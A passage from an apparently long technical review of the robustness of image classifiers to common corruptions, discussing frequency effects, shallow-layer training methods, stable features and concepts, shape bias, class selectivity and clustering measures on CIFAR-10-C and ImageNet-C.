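|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.7% | 72.7% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Gaussian noise in training | 92.3% | 79.1% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| Low-pass filter | 74.5% | 89.3% | 81.9% | 69.2% |
| High-pass filter | 53.7% | 64.5% | 88.1% | 78.1% |

Networks made to rely more on low frequencies were more accurate under noise and blur but less accurate under fog and reduced contrast. The high-pass filter lowered accuracy under every corruption in CIFAR-10-C, though least under fog. But on ImageNet, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% under fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% under low contrast.

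A corruption's frequencies do not fully explain its effect on a network. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as real fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves added to its images, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Real fog has structure that noise with the same spectrum lacks. Yin and colleagues also suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, where natural images have little energy, but has trouble doing without low ones.

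Unlike noise, blur changed the first layer's outputs in Dodge and Karam's VGG-16 only slightly, but it changed the last convolutional layer's outputs a great deal. Dodge and Karam suggest that the network may rely on textures, which blur removes. A corruption can therefore leave most of the first layer's activity in place and still remove the small part that later layers depend on.

### Shallow layers during training

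Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, argue that the shallow layers, those nearest the input, limit robustness, and that ordinary training makes them worse. They first measured the robustness gap of linear probes at layers 1, 10, 40 and 49 of ResNet-50. They compared a standard network with networks trained using three methods that improve robustness: AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each training image; Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels; and a modern recipe that combines several techniques. All three methods narrowed the gap substantially at layers 40 and 49, but left it nearly the same as in the standard network at layers 1 and 10.

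The unchanged gap near the input is only weak evidence that augmentation leaves those layers as vulnerable as before. Linear probes on the first layers of an ImageNet network usually classify poorly even on clean images, so corruption can't lower their accuracy much. The result does show that deep layers can become more robust without much visible improvement in the layers before them. This could happen if deep layers learn to ignore directions in which corruptions move their input.

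Yang and colleagues then computed CKA between a ResNet-18's representations of clean and corrupted images at different training epochs (passes through the training images), using corruption severities 3, 4 and 5. CKA fell steadily over training in the stem (the layers before the first main stage) and in stage 1, and fell further at higher severities. In deeper stages it fluctuated without a clear decline. They also estimated mutual information, which is roughly how well a corrupted image's representation identifies its clean counterpart among other images. It decreased over training in the stem and stage 1 and stayed about level in stage 4. They call this pattern robustness fading.

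They base their explanation on earlier findings that networks learn broad, low-frequency patterns first and fine textures later. Filters tuned to fine detail would also pass on more pixel noise, either because of the norm rule or because they average less. The curves are less conclusive than they look because CKA has known faults, and its floor may also move as the network trains.

Their interventions are stronger evidence because they change the shallow layers and measure the result. In a preliminary experiment, they froze shallow weights taken from early, middle or late in training and retrained everything above them. With early weights, the network's loss changed more gently as they perturbed the input. They turned this into two training methods:

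- Early-Phase Stabilization (EPS) trains the whole network up to a chosen epoch, then freezes the shallow layers while the deep ones continue.
- Asymmetric Weight Reversion (AWR) saves the shallow weights early on and restores them later in training. From then on the shallow layers train at a much lower learning rate, and the deep layers adapt to them at the normal one.

Neither method adds parameters or trains on corrupted images. The main test used ResNet-50, trained for 90 epochs on ImageNet without AugMix or Mixup.

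| Training method | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2% |
| Gabor layers (hand-designed filters near the input) | 37.5% |
| VOneNet (a front end modelled on the visual cortex) | 40.3% |
| DAMP (perturbs the weights during training) | 41.4% |
| EPS | 42.5% |
| AWR | 43.1% |
| AWR with a stronger training recipe | 46.5% |

Some of the 7.3-point gain in the last row comes from the stronger recipe, so the 3.9-point gain from AWR alone is a better estimate of the effect of restoring the shallow layers. That gain closes roughly a tenth of the standard network's estimated robustness gap. The Gabor result shows that changing the first layers does not always lead to an improvement.

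Both methods can reduce clean accuracy. Adding AWR to AugMix reduced mCE on ImageNet-C from 71.7 to 68.9, but clean accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 74.1%. EPS left clean accuracy at 76.2% and reduced mCE by only 0.9. The gains also shrink in real bad weather. When Yang and colleagues started a DeepLabV3+ network, which labels every pixel of a street scene, from their pretrained network, it improved by 3.7 points on synthetically corrupted images but by 0.1 on real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

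A control experiment that varied the epoch at which EPS freezes the shallow layers of a ResNet-18, from 0 to 40, complicates the claim that early training builds robust features. Robustness decreased slightly with later freezing but exceeded the standard network's at every setting. Under the published algorithm, freezing at epoch 0 leaves the shallow layers at their random starting weights. If untrained layers do as well as layers trained for a few epochs, the benefit comes from avoiding something that later training does to them, and early training need not have produced the robustness. Either way, standard training leaves the shallow layers less suited to corrupted images than simple alternatives do.

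EPS and AWR, which change the shallow layers, improved accuracy and also made the geometry of the representations more stable. Yang and colleagues compared effective rank, a measure of effective dimension like RankMe, on clean images and on corrupted images at all five severities. The difference between clean and corrupted images was consistently smaller with EPS and AWR than with standard training.

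### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Vision transformers process noise differently from the start because they first apply a large filter to each patch, often 16 × 16 or 32 × 32 pixels. Kim and colleagues prove that, for filters that mainly pass low frequencies, noise energy can fall in inverse proportion to the square of the filter's width, so doubling the patch width can cut it to a quarter.

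Their survey of 1,174 pretrained vision models supports this less clearly than they suggest, because they scored each model by how many places it climbed in the accuracy ranking when the images were noisy. A transformer with 32-pixel patches climbed 506 places and its 16-pixel counterpart climbed 375, but both lost almost the same accuracy (16.5 and 16.9 points). In another pair, trained on more data, the model with larger patches lost more accuracy (15.4 points against 13.3). Their controlled experiments with ResNet-50 provide better support, because larger first filters did improve accuracy under noise.

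After the first layer, self-attention in a transformer replaces each patch's representation with a weighted average over all patches. This averaging suppresses noise but also removes fine detail. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022) finds that self-attention acts as a low-pass filter on the grid of patches, while convolution acts as a high-pass filter. Consistent with this, random low-frequency noise did more harm to a vision transformer, and high-frequency noise did more harm to a ResNet. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) shows mathematically that the smoothing builds up with depth because other parts of the network can slow the loss of high frequencies but cannot selectively restore them.

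In *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022) fed pure Gaussian noise into a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50 and tracked its magnitude block by block. The magnitude fell rapidly over the transformer's blocks. In ResNet-50 it fell where the network reduces its resolution, levelled off across the ordinary convolutional blocks between those steps, and ended higher than in the transformer. Pure noise is an unusual input, though, and this test cannot capture how the ReLU's shift depends on an image's clean activations.

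In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) studied the transformers inside object detectors. They used UMAP to project the representations of clean images and their heavily pixelated versions into two dimensions. The two sets were further apart at the second and fourth blocks than in the deepest layers, where they overlapped more. This suggests that the corruption disturbs shallow layers most and that later layers bring the representations back together. However, UMAP does not preserve distances faithfully, and overlap between the two sets does not show that each pixelated image has returned to the position of its clean version.

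Probes on corrupted images compare more directly what each layer retains. Uselis and Oh (2025) froze ResNets and vision transformers and trained linear probes on their representations of corrupted images. They then compared the best intermediate layer with the last layer before the classification head (*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*).

| Advantage of the best intermediate layer | ResNet | Vision transformer |
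|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | +6.3 points | +1.3 points |
| CIFAR-100-C | +1.6 points | −0.2 points |

In the ResNets, a middle layer held class information that the last layer had lost or had encoded in a form a linear probe could not decode. In the transformers, the difference was small. Intermediate layers usually have more components, which gives a probe more inputs, but Uselis and Oh report similar findings after controlling for this.

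Architecture is only part of the explanation. When Yang and colleagues applied EPS on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the average mCE over four corruption benchmarks fell by 10.8 in a Wide ResNet-50 but by only 1.6 in MobileNetV2, although both are convolutional. It fell by 4.7 in EfficientFormer-L1 and 0.6 in MobileViT-S, which both include self-attention. Preprocessing also matters. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP transformer to recognise pet breeds, changing only the constants that rescale its pixel values raised accuracy on noisy test images from 76.3% to 87.2%. They attribute the difference to CLIP's smaller constants, which magnify noise by up to 1.91 times as much as the alternative does. But those constants magnify the image by the same factor, so scaling alone cannot be the whole explanation.

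### Early, late or throughout

Corruptions damage activations throughout the network, but how the damage changes with depth depends on the corruption. Noise alters the first layer's activations, and the random part of this change shrinks in later layers while the shift persists. In Dodge and Karam's example, blur barely changes the first layer's activations but has a large effect on the last layer's. Two other results also suggest late damage in convolutional networks. Uselis and Oh's probes lose accuracy between the middle and last layers, and in *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang and colleagues find that the share of stable features in ResNet-18 falls with depth. The more limited evidence from transformers suggests a large early disturbance that later layers partly reduce.

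Repairs near the input work well, but this does not prove that the damage arises there. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) reports that retraining only the first block of a network on corrupted CIFAR images matches or beats retraining all of it, though the advantage shrinks as the training set grows. Correcting the first block keeps the altered input from reaching later layers, even if little of the final error arose in that block. A small training set also favours adjusting fewer weights. AugMix and Mixup narrow the gap between clean and corrupted images mainly in deep layers, so a network can also compensate after the corruption has passed through its early layers.

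A network may become more robust with little change in how similar its representations of clean and corrupted images are. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) compared a standard vision transformer with one fine-tuned on blurred images. It converted each network's activations into a large set of features, few of which are active at once, and computed the cosine similarity between the features of clean and blurred versions of the same patches. The fine-tuned network was more robust, but the two networks had nearly identical distributions of cosine similarity.

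## Which features stay stable and which do not

A stable feature has nearly the same value for a clean image and its corrupted copy. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang and colleagues turn this into a test with a threshold, γ. A feature with clean value z and corrupted value ẑ passes the test for a given corruption if

D(z, ẑ) < γ

where D is a measure of distortion. They call the features that pass robust and the others non-robust. Both terms come from research on adversarial perturbations, where Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) defined a robust feature as one that still helps to predict the class after an attacker has altered the image. Yang and colleagues drop the requirement that the feature be useful and study its effect on predictions separately.

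A feature can be stable but useless, like a channel that outputs zero for every image. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) found a milder version of this in video models. VideoPrism's representations of clean and corrupted videos had a cosine similarity close to 1 even at the highest severity, but the model kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy than any other in the comparison. V-JEPA had a lower cosine similarity and kept the largest share.

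### Feature change divided by pixel change

Yang and colleagues measure distortion as the change in a feature relative to the change in the image:

D = |z − ẑ| / |x − x′|

Here x and x′ are the clean and corrupted pixels, z and ẑ are a channel's output grids for each, and the bars stand for a norm. If the typical pixel changes by 0.1 and the typical output by 0.3, D is 3.

Yang and colleagues computed this ratio at several depths of a pretrained ResNet-18. Under Gaussian noise and fog, the share of features below a given threshold was high after the first stage, lower in the middle of the network and lowest near the end. The decline was steepest for strict thresholds, and the other corruptions in ImageNet-C gave similar curves. They suggest that deep features are more fragile because they draw on large areas of the image and so respond to changes across the whole image.

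The decline is hard to interpret because a ratio of norms depends on the scale of each layer's activations. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's predictions unchanged, because the ReLU preserves the factor of ten. But every feature in the first of these two layers would then have a ratio ten times as high, and many that counted as stable would fail the test. Activations in a ResNet can easily differ in scale from layer to layer, because each block adds its output to its input. Yang and colleagues describe their norm as normalised but do not give the formula, and dividing by the number of outputs would not remove the problem.

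A fairer comparison would divide a feature's change by how much the feature normally varies between clean images. A shift of 0.3 is large for a feature that varies by 0.2 across the dataset and small for one that varies by 5. Without this step, the falling curves could partly reflect growing activations. On corrupted images, the linear probes of Uselis and Oh lose accuracy between the middle and last layers of a ResNet. This is better evidence that convolutional networks lose usable information with depth, because a linear probe can adjust its weights to any scale.

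Dividing feature change by pixel change also makes corruptions hard to compare. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, measured how much several corruptions change the pixels of ImageNet pictures. Their figures imply that, at severity 3, fog typically changes the pixels about five times as much as JPEG compression does. A feature that moves equally far under both therefore looks about five times as stable under fog.

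### Keeping half of the first layer's channels

Yang and colleagues also tested whether stable features make a network robust. They averaged the ratio over many images for each channel in the stem of ResNet-18, ranked the channels, and split them into a more stable half and a less stable half. They then set one half to zero. Since the rest of the network had never received such an input, they trained a new linear head on clean images, both for the full network and for versions cut off at three depths, and measured the robustness gap.

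The gap was clearly narrower with the stable half at every depth and for all 15 corruption types. Perturbing clean images also raised the network's loss more gradually. All the channels in this experiment come from the same layer, so differences in scale between layers cannot explain the result.

Differences in scale between channels might explain why some look more stable than others. In the first layer, before the ReLU, a filter multiplies the standard deviation of Gaussian pixel noise by the filter's norm. ResNet-18 also rescales each channel by a learned factor. Ranking channels by stability under noise is therefore close to ranking them by how weakly they respond to anything. Halving all of a filter's weights would make it look twice as stable, but the ratio of image signal to noise in its output would not change.

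This matters because weak channels may carry less of the image to the later layers, and Yang and colleagues compare the halves only by the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy. If the stable half gave 40% accuracy on clean images and 25% on corrupted ones, and the fragile half gave 60% and 40%, the stable half would have the narrower gap (15 points against 20) but still be the worse classifier on corrupted images. The experiment shows that the choice of first-layer channels affects how much accuracy the network loses to corruption, but not that the stable channels are the ones a network needs.

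### A training method built on stable filters

The training method that gives *Suppress and Diversify* its name acts on the stem during the first few epochs:

1. After each of five early epochs, it compares the stem's outputs for a batch of clean images with those for corrupted copies, using CKA. It keeps the set of filters with the best score so far. The score includes a bonus for later epochs, because filters become better at separating classes as training goes on.
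2. It discards the less stable half of this set and fills the gap with altered copies of the stable half. It makes each copy by shuffling the filter's input channels and then flipping or transposing its weights.
3. It puts the new filters into the stem, freezes them, and trains the rest of the network as usual.

The method uses the corrupted images only to choose filters, never to train the network. By default, these images have altered contrast and added noise, and ImageNet-C also includes both changes. This overlap doesn't seem to explain the gains, since low-frequency perturbations and RandAugment, a standard set of random image edits, worked almost as well in step 1.

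On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached 42.7% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for the baseline. With stronger augmentation, it reached 46.3%. The mean corruption error (mCE) fell in a wide range of networks, usually with a small drop in clean accuracy.

| Network | Clean accuracy, before → after | mCE on ImageNet-C, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% → 74.5% | 76.7 → 72.4 |
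| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 76.2% → 74.9% | 72.8 → 68.1 |
| VGG-19 | 73.9% → 75.9% | 81.6 → 79.7 |
| MobileNetV2, modern recipe | 72.1% → 72.5% | 86.1 → 78.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, modern recipe | 84.0% → 82.9% | 53.6 → 50.7 |

Transformers improved less. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the average mCE over four corruption benchmarks fell from 77.2 to 76.2 in a small vision transformer. In EfficientFormer-L1, the error on the standard corruptions rose slightly.

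Selecting stable filters explains only part of the improvement. In ResNet-18, it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 32.9% to 33.5%, and adding the altered copies raised it to 34.8%. The kind of alteration hardly mattered, since Yang and colleagues got within 0.3 points of the result with flips and transpositions when they tried adding random noise to the filters' weights. Accuracy ranged from 34.2% to 37.6% across eight random seeds, so the method beat the reported baseline every time, but that range is too wide for a one-point difference between variants to mean much.

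Freezing may also contribute. Early-Phase Stabilization, which freezes shallow layers early without selecting anything, brought ResNet-50 to 42.5%, only 0.2 points below the full method. But ResNet-18 still reached 34.3% to 35.0% when Yang and colleagues let the new filters keep learning, which counts against freezing as an explanation.

The choice of stability measure involves a trade-off between accuracy on clean and corrupted images. When Yang and colleagues chose filters by the distance between clean and corrupted outputs instead of by CKA, ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images rose to 36.8%, but its clean accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.4%. Features that change little under corruption may also be less sensitive to details that help classify clean images.

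### Named concepts on top of CLIP

Channels in the stem have no obvious meaning, so it is hard to say what the stable ones have in common. This is easier with concept bottleneck models, which first score the image on many concepts, such as "has a curved beak", and then compute the class from those scores alone with a linear head. A person can read the highest scores as an explanation of the prediction.

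Zhang and colleagues studied three of these models on ImageNet and on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. All three use the same frozen CLIP vision transformer, which represents an image as 512 numbers, and they differ in where the concepts come from:

- DCBM cuts segments out of training images, groups similar ones, and uses the CLIP representation of a typical crop from each group as a concept. It has 2,048 concepts for ImageNet.
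- Label-free CBM starts from a list of concept names and learns to score them with the help of CLIP's text network. It has 4,589 concepts for ImageNet.
- Post-hoc CBM uses the same 4,589 names for ImageNet, with CLIP's representations of the names as concepts. For CUB, it uses 112 labelled bird attributes.

Before passing a concept's score to the head, the model standardises it by subtracting the concept's mean over clean images and dividing by its standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues fitted every part of the model on clean images, left it unchanged, and then applied ten corruptions at five severities. Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression came from ImageNet-C. The other six imitate faulty or dirty sensors: random dead pixels, salt-and-pepper noise, small scattered obstructions, one large masked patch, missing rows and columns, and a regular grid of missing pixels.

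The table gives their results at severity 5, averaged over the ten corruptions. In each cell, the first figure is for ImageNet and the second for CUB.

| | DCBM | Label-free CBM | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 70% / 76% | 75% / 75% | 72% / 78% |
| Cosine between clean and corrupted CLIP representations | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.73 |
| Images whose top concept changes | 91% / 100% | 83% / 94% | 82% / 89% |
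| Overlap of the top five concepts | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.10 | 0.16 / 0.16 |
| Rank correlation of all concept scores | 0.41 / 0.20 | 0.48 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.49 |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 27% / 16% | 35% / 23% | 32% / 29% |

Gaussian noise did the most harm, leaving 5 to 9% accuracy on ImageNet. The large masked patch did the least harm on ImageNet, leaving 47 to 54% accuracy.

Corruption does much of its damage to the CLIP representation before the concept layer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it largely preserves the representation's direction and does its main damage by reordering the concepts, but this overstates how much of the direction is preserved. According to Liang and colleagues, even unrelated images have an average cosine of about 0.47 in CLIP. On a scale where 0.47 is 0% retention and 1 is 100%, a cosine of 0.72 is 47% retention, and the cosine of 0.59 for Gaussian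 noise is 23%. These percentages are rough because Liang and colleagues measured the 0.47 on other images.

Corruption does reorder the concepts, but a new top concept is not in itself a sign of serious damage. With thousands of concepts, the highest score often leads by a small margin, so a slight shift can change the order. On CIFAR-10, the mildest level of dead pixels changed DCBM's top concept in 78% of images, while its accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93%. Zhang and colleagues also show a cockatoo image in which motion blur reorders the concepts without changing the predicted class.

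DCBM reorders most because of how it scales its scores. It first passes them through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. With 2,048 nearly equal scores, each output is tiny and varies by only about 0.00001 between clean images. Standardising then divides by this variation, which magnifies every change. When Zhang and colleagues removed random pixels from the cockatoo picture, the output for its top concept fell from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The standardised value fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the prediction changed to an egret. A monitor that tracked only the overall size of the outputs would miss this change, because the softmax keeps their sum at 1.

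### Which concepts move, and what they look like

To compare concepts, Zhang and colleagues compute a shift score for each one:

d_k = (1/50) × Σ mean |a_k(x′) − a_k(x)|

a_k(x) is the pre-softmax score of concept k for a clean image x, and a_k(x′) is the score for its corrupted copy x′. The mean is over images, and the sum is over the 50 combinations of corruption and severity. A low d_k means that concept k is stable.

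Most concepts moved little, and a minority moved several times as far. In DCBM, the most common shift was about 0.05 and the largest about 0.12. The two models with text-based concepts had the same lopsided distribution. Fragility rankings were only moderately consistent across corruptions. The ranking from a single corruption had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.71 with the average ranking, but leaving any one corruption out barely changed that average ranking.

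DCBM's concepts are image crops, so they can be viewed directly. The most stable are large, sharp, roughly square crops of whole objects, and the most fragile are small, thin, low-resolution slivers. CLIP enlarges any crop whose shorter side is below 224 pixels, as it does for about half of the 2,048 concepts, and this blurs the tiny ones. Concepts tended to shift more the shorter this side was, with a rank correlation of −0.56. The correlation was strong for noise and blur and weak for missing or hidden pixels.

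Zhang and colleagues then tested whether low resolution causes the instability. They took crops belonging to stable concepts, shrank each crop's shorter side to 16 pixels, and ran them through CLIP again to get new concept vectors. The median shift rose from 0.044 to 0.106, close to that of the most fragile concepts. Running the crops through CLIP again without shrinking them changed nothing.

One possible reason is that a blurry crop's representation partly encodes "poor picture" as well as the object. Any corruption that makes a picture look worse would then move its representation towards all the concepts taken from blurry crops. Scale also affects the shifts, as it did the norm ratio. DCBM divides each score by the squared length of the concept's vector, so a longer vector gives a smaller shift for the same movement. Accounting for vector length weakened the correlation with crop size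 only a little, to −0.46. For Post-hoc CBM on CUB, where the vectors have no common scale, Zhang and colleagues rank concepts by d_k divided by the score's standard deviation over clean images. A comparison across layers would need the same correction.

### Retraining the head on stable concepts

If the head makes errors because it relies on fragile concepts, removing them should help. Zhang and colleagues deleted the concepts that shifted most, trained a new head on the rest, and compared it with the original head and with heads trained on random subsets of the same size. They trained all the heads on clean images and refitted none to corrupted ones, so the new heads can gain accuracy only by relying on different features. The table gives accuracy at severity 3, averaged over the ten corruptions, with changes in percentage points.

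| Dataset and model | Concepts kept | Original head | Change with stable concepts | Change with random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DCBM | 1,200 of 2,048 | 45.1% | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| ImageNet, Label-free CBM | 3,600 of 4,589 | 53.2% | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| ImageNet, Post-hoc CBM | 3,600 of 4,589 | 49.7% | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| CUB, DCBM | 256 of 1,024 | 35.1% | +9.5 | −1.7 |
| CUB, Label-free CBM | 206 of 329 | 39.7% | +3.2 | −1.2 |
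| CUB, Post-hoc CBM | 84 of 112 | 50.8% | +1.8 | −2.1 |

Keeping only the stable concepts beat the original head in all six cases, while keeping a random subset never did, so the gain comes from which concepts remain rather than from having fewer. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points, except in Post-hoc CBM on CUB, where it fell by 1.6. Both the ranking and the choice of how many concepts to keep used corrupted training images. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the concepts without the corruption used for testing, accuracy still exceeded that of the original head for every model on both datasets.

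In DCBM, about half the advantage of keeping stable concepts comes from crop resolution. With 200 concepts kept on ImageNet, the most stable ones gave 4.7 points more accuracy on corrupted images than random ones. Keeping the largest crops, which requires no corrupted images, gave 2.5 points, or 53% of that gain. Crop size does not explain the other 2.2 points. When Zhang and colleagues statistically removed the effect of resolution from the shift scores, the ranking still beat random subsets by 3.1 points.

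The ImageNet gains are small compared with the accuracy lost by using a concept layer. A linear probe trained on clean CLIP representations reached 56.7% on corrupted ImageNet images and 59.1% on corrupted CUB images, more than any of the concept models before or after pruning. Stability is a reasonable way to choose among concepts, but most of the accuracy gap has other causes. The evidence also covers only one CLIP network and artificial corruptions.

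### Texture and shape

The whole objects and slivers in DCBM fit an older idea about stable features. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, such as fur or scales, and proposed that a preference for shape would make them more robust. When they trained networks on stylised images, whose textures no longer indicate the class, the networks relied more on shape and did better on some tests, including those with common corruptions. The idea is plausible because blur and noise obscure fine texture before they hide an object's outline.

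Later experiments separated the effect of preferring shape from the effect of the training images that produce this preference. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) reports that training on edge maps, outline drawings of the images, strengthened the preference for shape but did not consistently help against corruptions. Only changing the style of the training images improved robustness considerably. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that training against adversarial perturbations switched networks' preference from texture to shape but did not improve their performance on ImageNet-C. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, point to another training method that increased the preference for shape but not robustness to corruptions.

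Training on stylised images may improve robustness because it exposes the network to unusual textures, whether or not the network learns to use shape. Many corruptions also damage outlines. Noise activates edge filters where there is no edge, and elastic distortion bends outlines. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024), a review of this work, treats the benefit of shape preference as an unproven hypothesis.

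### Features that respond to one class or to many

Another property that might make features stable is how many classes they respond to. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, measure this with a selectivity index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to frogs scores 1. A unit with an average of 0.9 for frogs and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8.

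Leavitt and Morcos controlled selectivity by adding the term −α × (mean SI) to the training loss, so that a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18 at each value of α on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and tested them on a corrupted version of it. With α = −2, average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 13.5% to 17%, with gains for all 15 corruption types. Raising selectivity either made no difference or reduced accuracy. Their earlier workshop paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), divides corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy to account for changes in clean accuracy. By this measure, lower selectivity still helped with 12 of the 15 types.

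The effect was reversed for adversarial perturbations, where networks with lower selectivity lost more accuracy. Training for robustness also changed selectivity, with AugMix lowering it and training on adversarial examples raising it.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that stable individual features make a network robust. Leavitt and Morcos measured how much a tiny change in the pixels can change each unit's activation, which is close to Yang and colleagues' ratio for very small changes. Units in the low-selectivity networks were more sensitive on average, yet those networks were more accurate on corrupted images.

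A likely explanation is that class information in these networks is spread over many units. Corruption also caused changes along more directions, and many small, unrelated errors partly cancel when the head adds them up. An attacker can push all the units towards the same wrong class, so the errors no longer cancel and the greater sensitivity becomes a weakness. However, the accuracies here are very low, and Leavitt and Morcos tested only convolutional networks.

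Work with sparse autoencoders suggests that the opposite kind of feature, one with a single meaning, is more robust to noise. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any image, so each tends to have a single meaning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, applied one to a ResNet-18 that had learned from unlabelled images. They also trained a second network whose final features could not be negative, which made each feature respond almost only to images of one class. They then trained linear classifiers on each set of features, using clean images from 100 ImageNet classes. On clean test images, classifiers using the two kinds of single-meaning feature were about as accurate as those using ordinary features (66.2% and 66.7%, against 66.8%). On noisy images, both were more accurate, and their advantage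 grew with the strength of the noise.

The findings may be compatible, because the interventions act in different places. Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity in all the convolutional layers, while the autoencoder left the network unchanged and altered only its final representation. The autoencoder also kept only the strongest features for each image, which would discard many of the small activations that noise produces in features that should be inactive, regardless of what those features represent.

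The stability of sparse features does not always explain why a network is robust. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuning a transformer on blurred images raised its accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% without making its sparse features more stable. The gain did not carry over to noisy images. The fine-tuned network favoured the correct class at an earlier layer than before, so the improvement may come from how later layers combine features that are still just as unstable.

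## Structure and accuracy on the same corrupted images

The most direct way to test whether representation structure outlasts accuracy is to measure both in one network, on the same corrupted images, as severity rises. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) does this with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10-C. It reports accuracy alongside two scores for how well the images cluster by class, and the two scores support opposite conclusions.

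### Clustering 200 images by distance

Athreya and Rosen took a ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, pretrained on a large dataset related to ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each run used 200 test images, 20 from each of the ten classes, and they averaged the results over three random draws (seeds). They applied one corruption from each family (Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression) at severities 1, 3 and 5, and recorded the representations in the last of the transformer's 12 layers (layer 11, counting from 0).

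The clustering has four steps:

1. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of the 200 representations.
2. Start with each image in a cluster of its own and slowly raise a distance threshold. Whenever two images are closer than the threshold, merge their clusters. Clusters can only merge, so their number falls from 200 to 1.
3. At each threshold where a merge happens, compare the clusters with the true classes. Global purity is ordinary cluster purity, taken over all 200 images. Per-class purity looks at each class in turn and takes the share of its images that sit together in one cluster, then averages over the classes.
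4. Choose the threshold with the highest value of 0.7 × global purity + 0.3 × per-class purity, and report both scores there.

Athreya and Rosen describe this using persistent homology, a branch of topology, but note that it contains essentially the same information as single-linkage clustering, a standard statistical method. The two scores measure different kinds of damage. If the 20 frog images split into two clusters of ten, per-class purity for frogs falls to 0.5 but global purity doesn't change. Merging all the frogs with all the trucks lowers only global purity.

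| Corruption and severity | Accuracy | Per-class purity | Global purity | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.8% | 0.87 | 0.96 | 33 |
| Gaussian noise, 1 | 88.7% | 0.69 | 0.96 | 58 |
| Gaussian noise, 3 | 75.2% | 0.57 | 0.93 | 83 |
| Gaussian noise, 5 | 68.3% | 0.37 | 0.95 | 128 |
| Motion blur, 3 | 85.7% | 0.62 | 0.95 | 76 |
| Motion blur, 5 | 81.8% | 0.52 | 0.95 | 94 |
| Fog, 3 | 92.2% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 34 |
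| Fog, 5 | 75.8% | 0.53 | 0.92 | 94 |
| JPEG compression, 3 | 85.2% | 0.64 | 0.96 | 77 |
| JPEG compression, 5 | 80.0% | 0.56 | 0.96 | 89 |

Under the harshest Gaussian noise, accuracy falls from 95.8% to 68.3%, or 71% of its clean value. Global purity keeps 99% of its clean value, so by that score structure barely changes. Per-class purity keeps only 43%, a much larger relative loss than accuracy's.

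Subtracting each measure's floor does not settle whether structure outlasts accuracy, because per-class purity then has lower retention than accuracy and global purity has higher. Accuracy retention is 68% after subtracting the 10% expected from guessing. Per-class purity retention is 39% after subtracting its minimum of 0.05, which occurs when each of a class's 20 images is in its own cluster. Global purity retention is still 99% after subtracting the obvious floor of 0.10, the value when all the images share one cluster.

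### Why global purity stays high

Global purity is weak evidence here because its minimum rises as the structure breaks up into more clusters. An image in a cluster of its own always counts as pure, and every cluster contributes at least one image to the total, so global purity cannot be lower than the number of clusters divided by the number of images. That minimum is 0.17 with 33 clusters and 0.64 with the 128 clusters found at severity 5, even if the images are grouped at random.

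On clean images, the transformer's early layers (0 to 4) have a global purity of 1.00 and a per-class purity of 0.05 or 0.06, with 198 or 199 clusters for 200 images. The method finds practically no class structure in these layers, yet their global purity is higher than layer 11's. Global purity is at least 0.95 in every layer.

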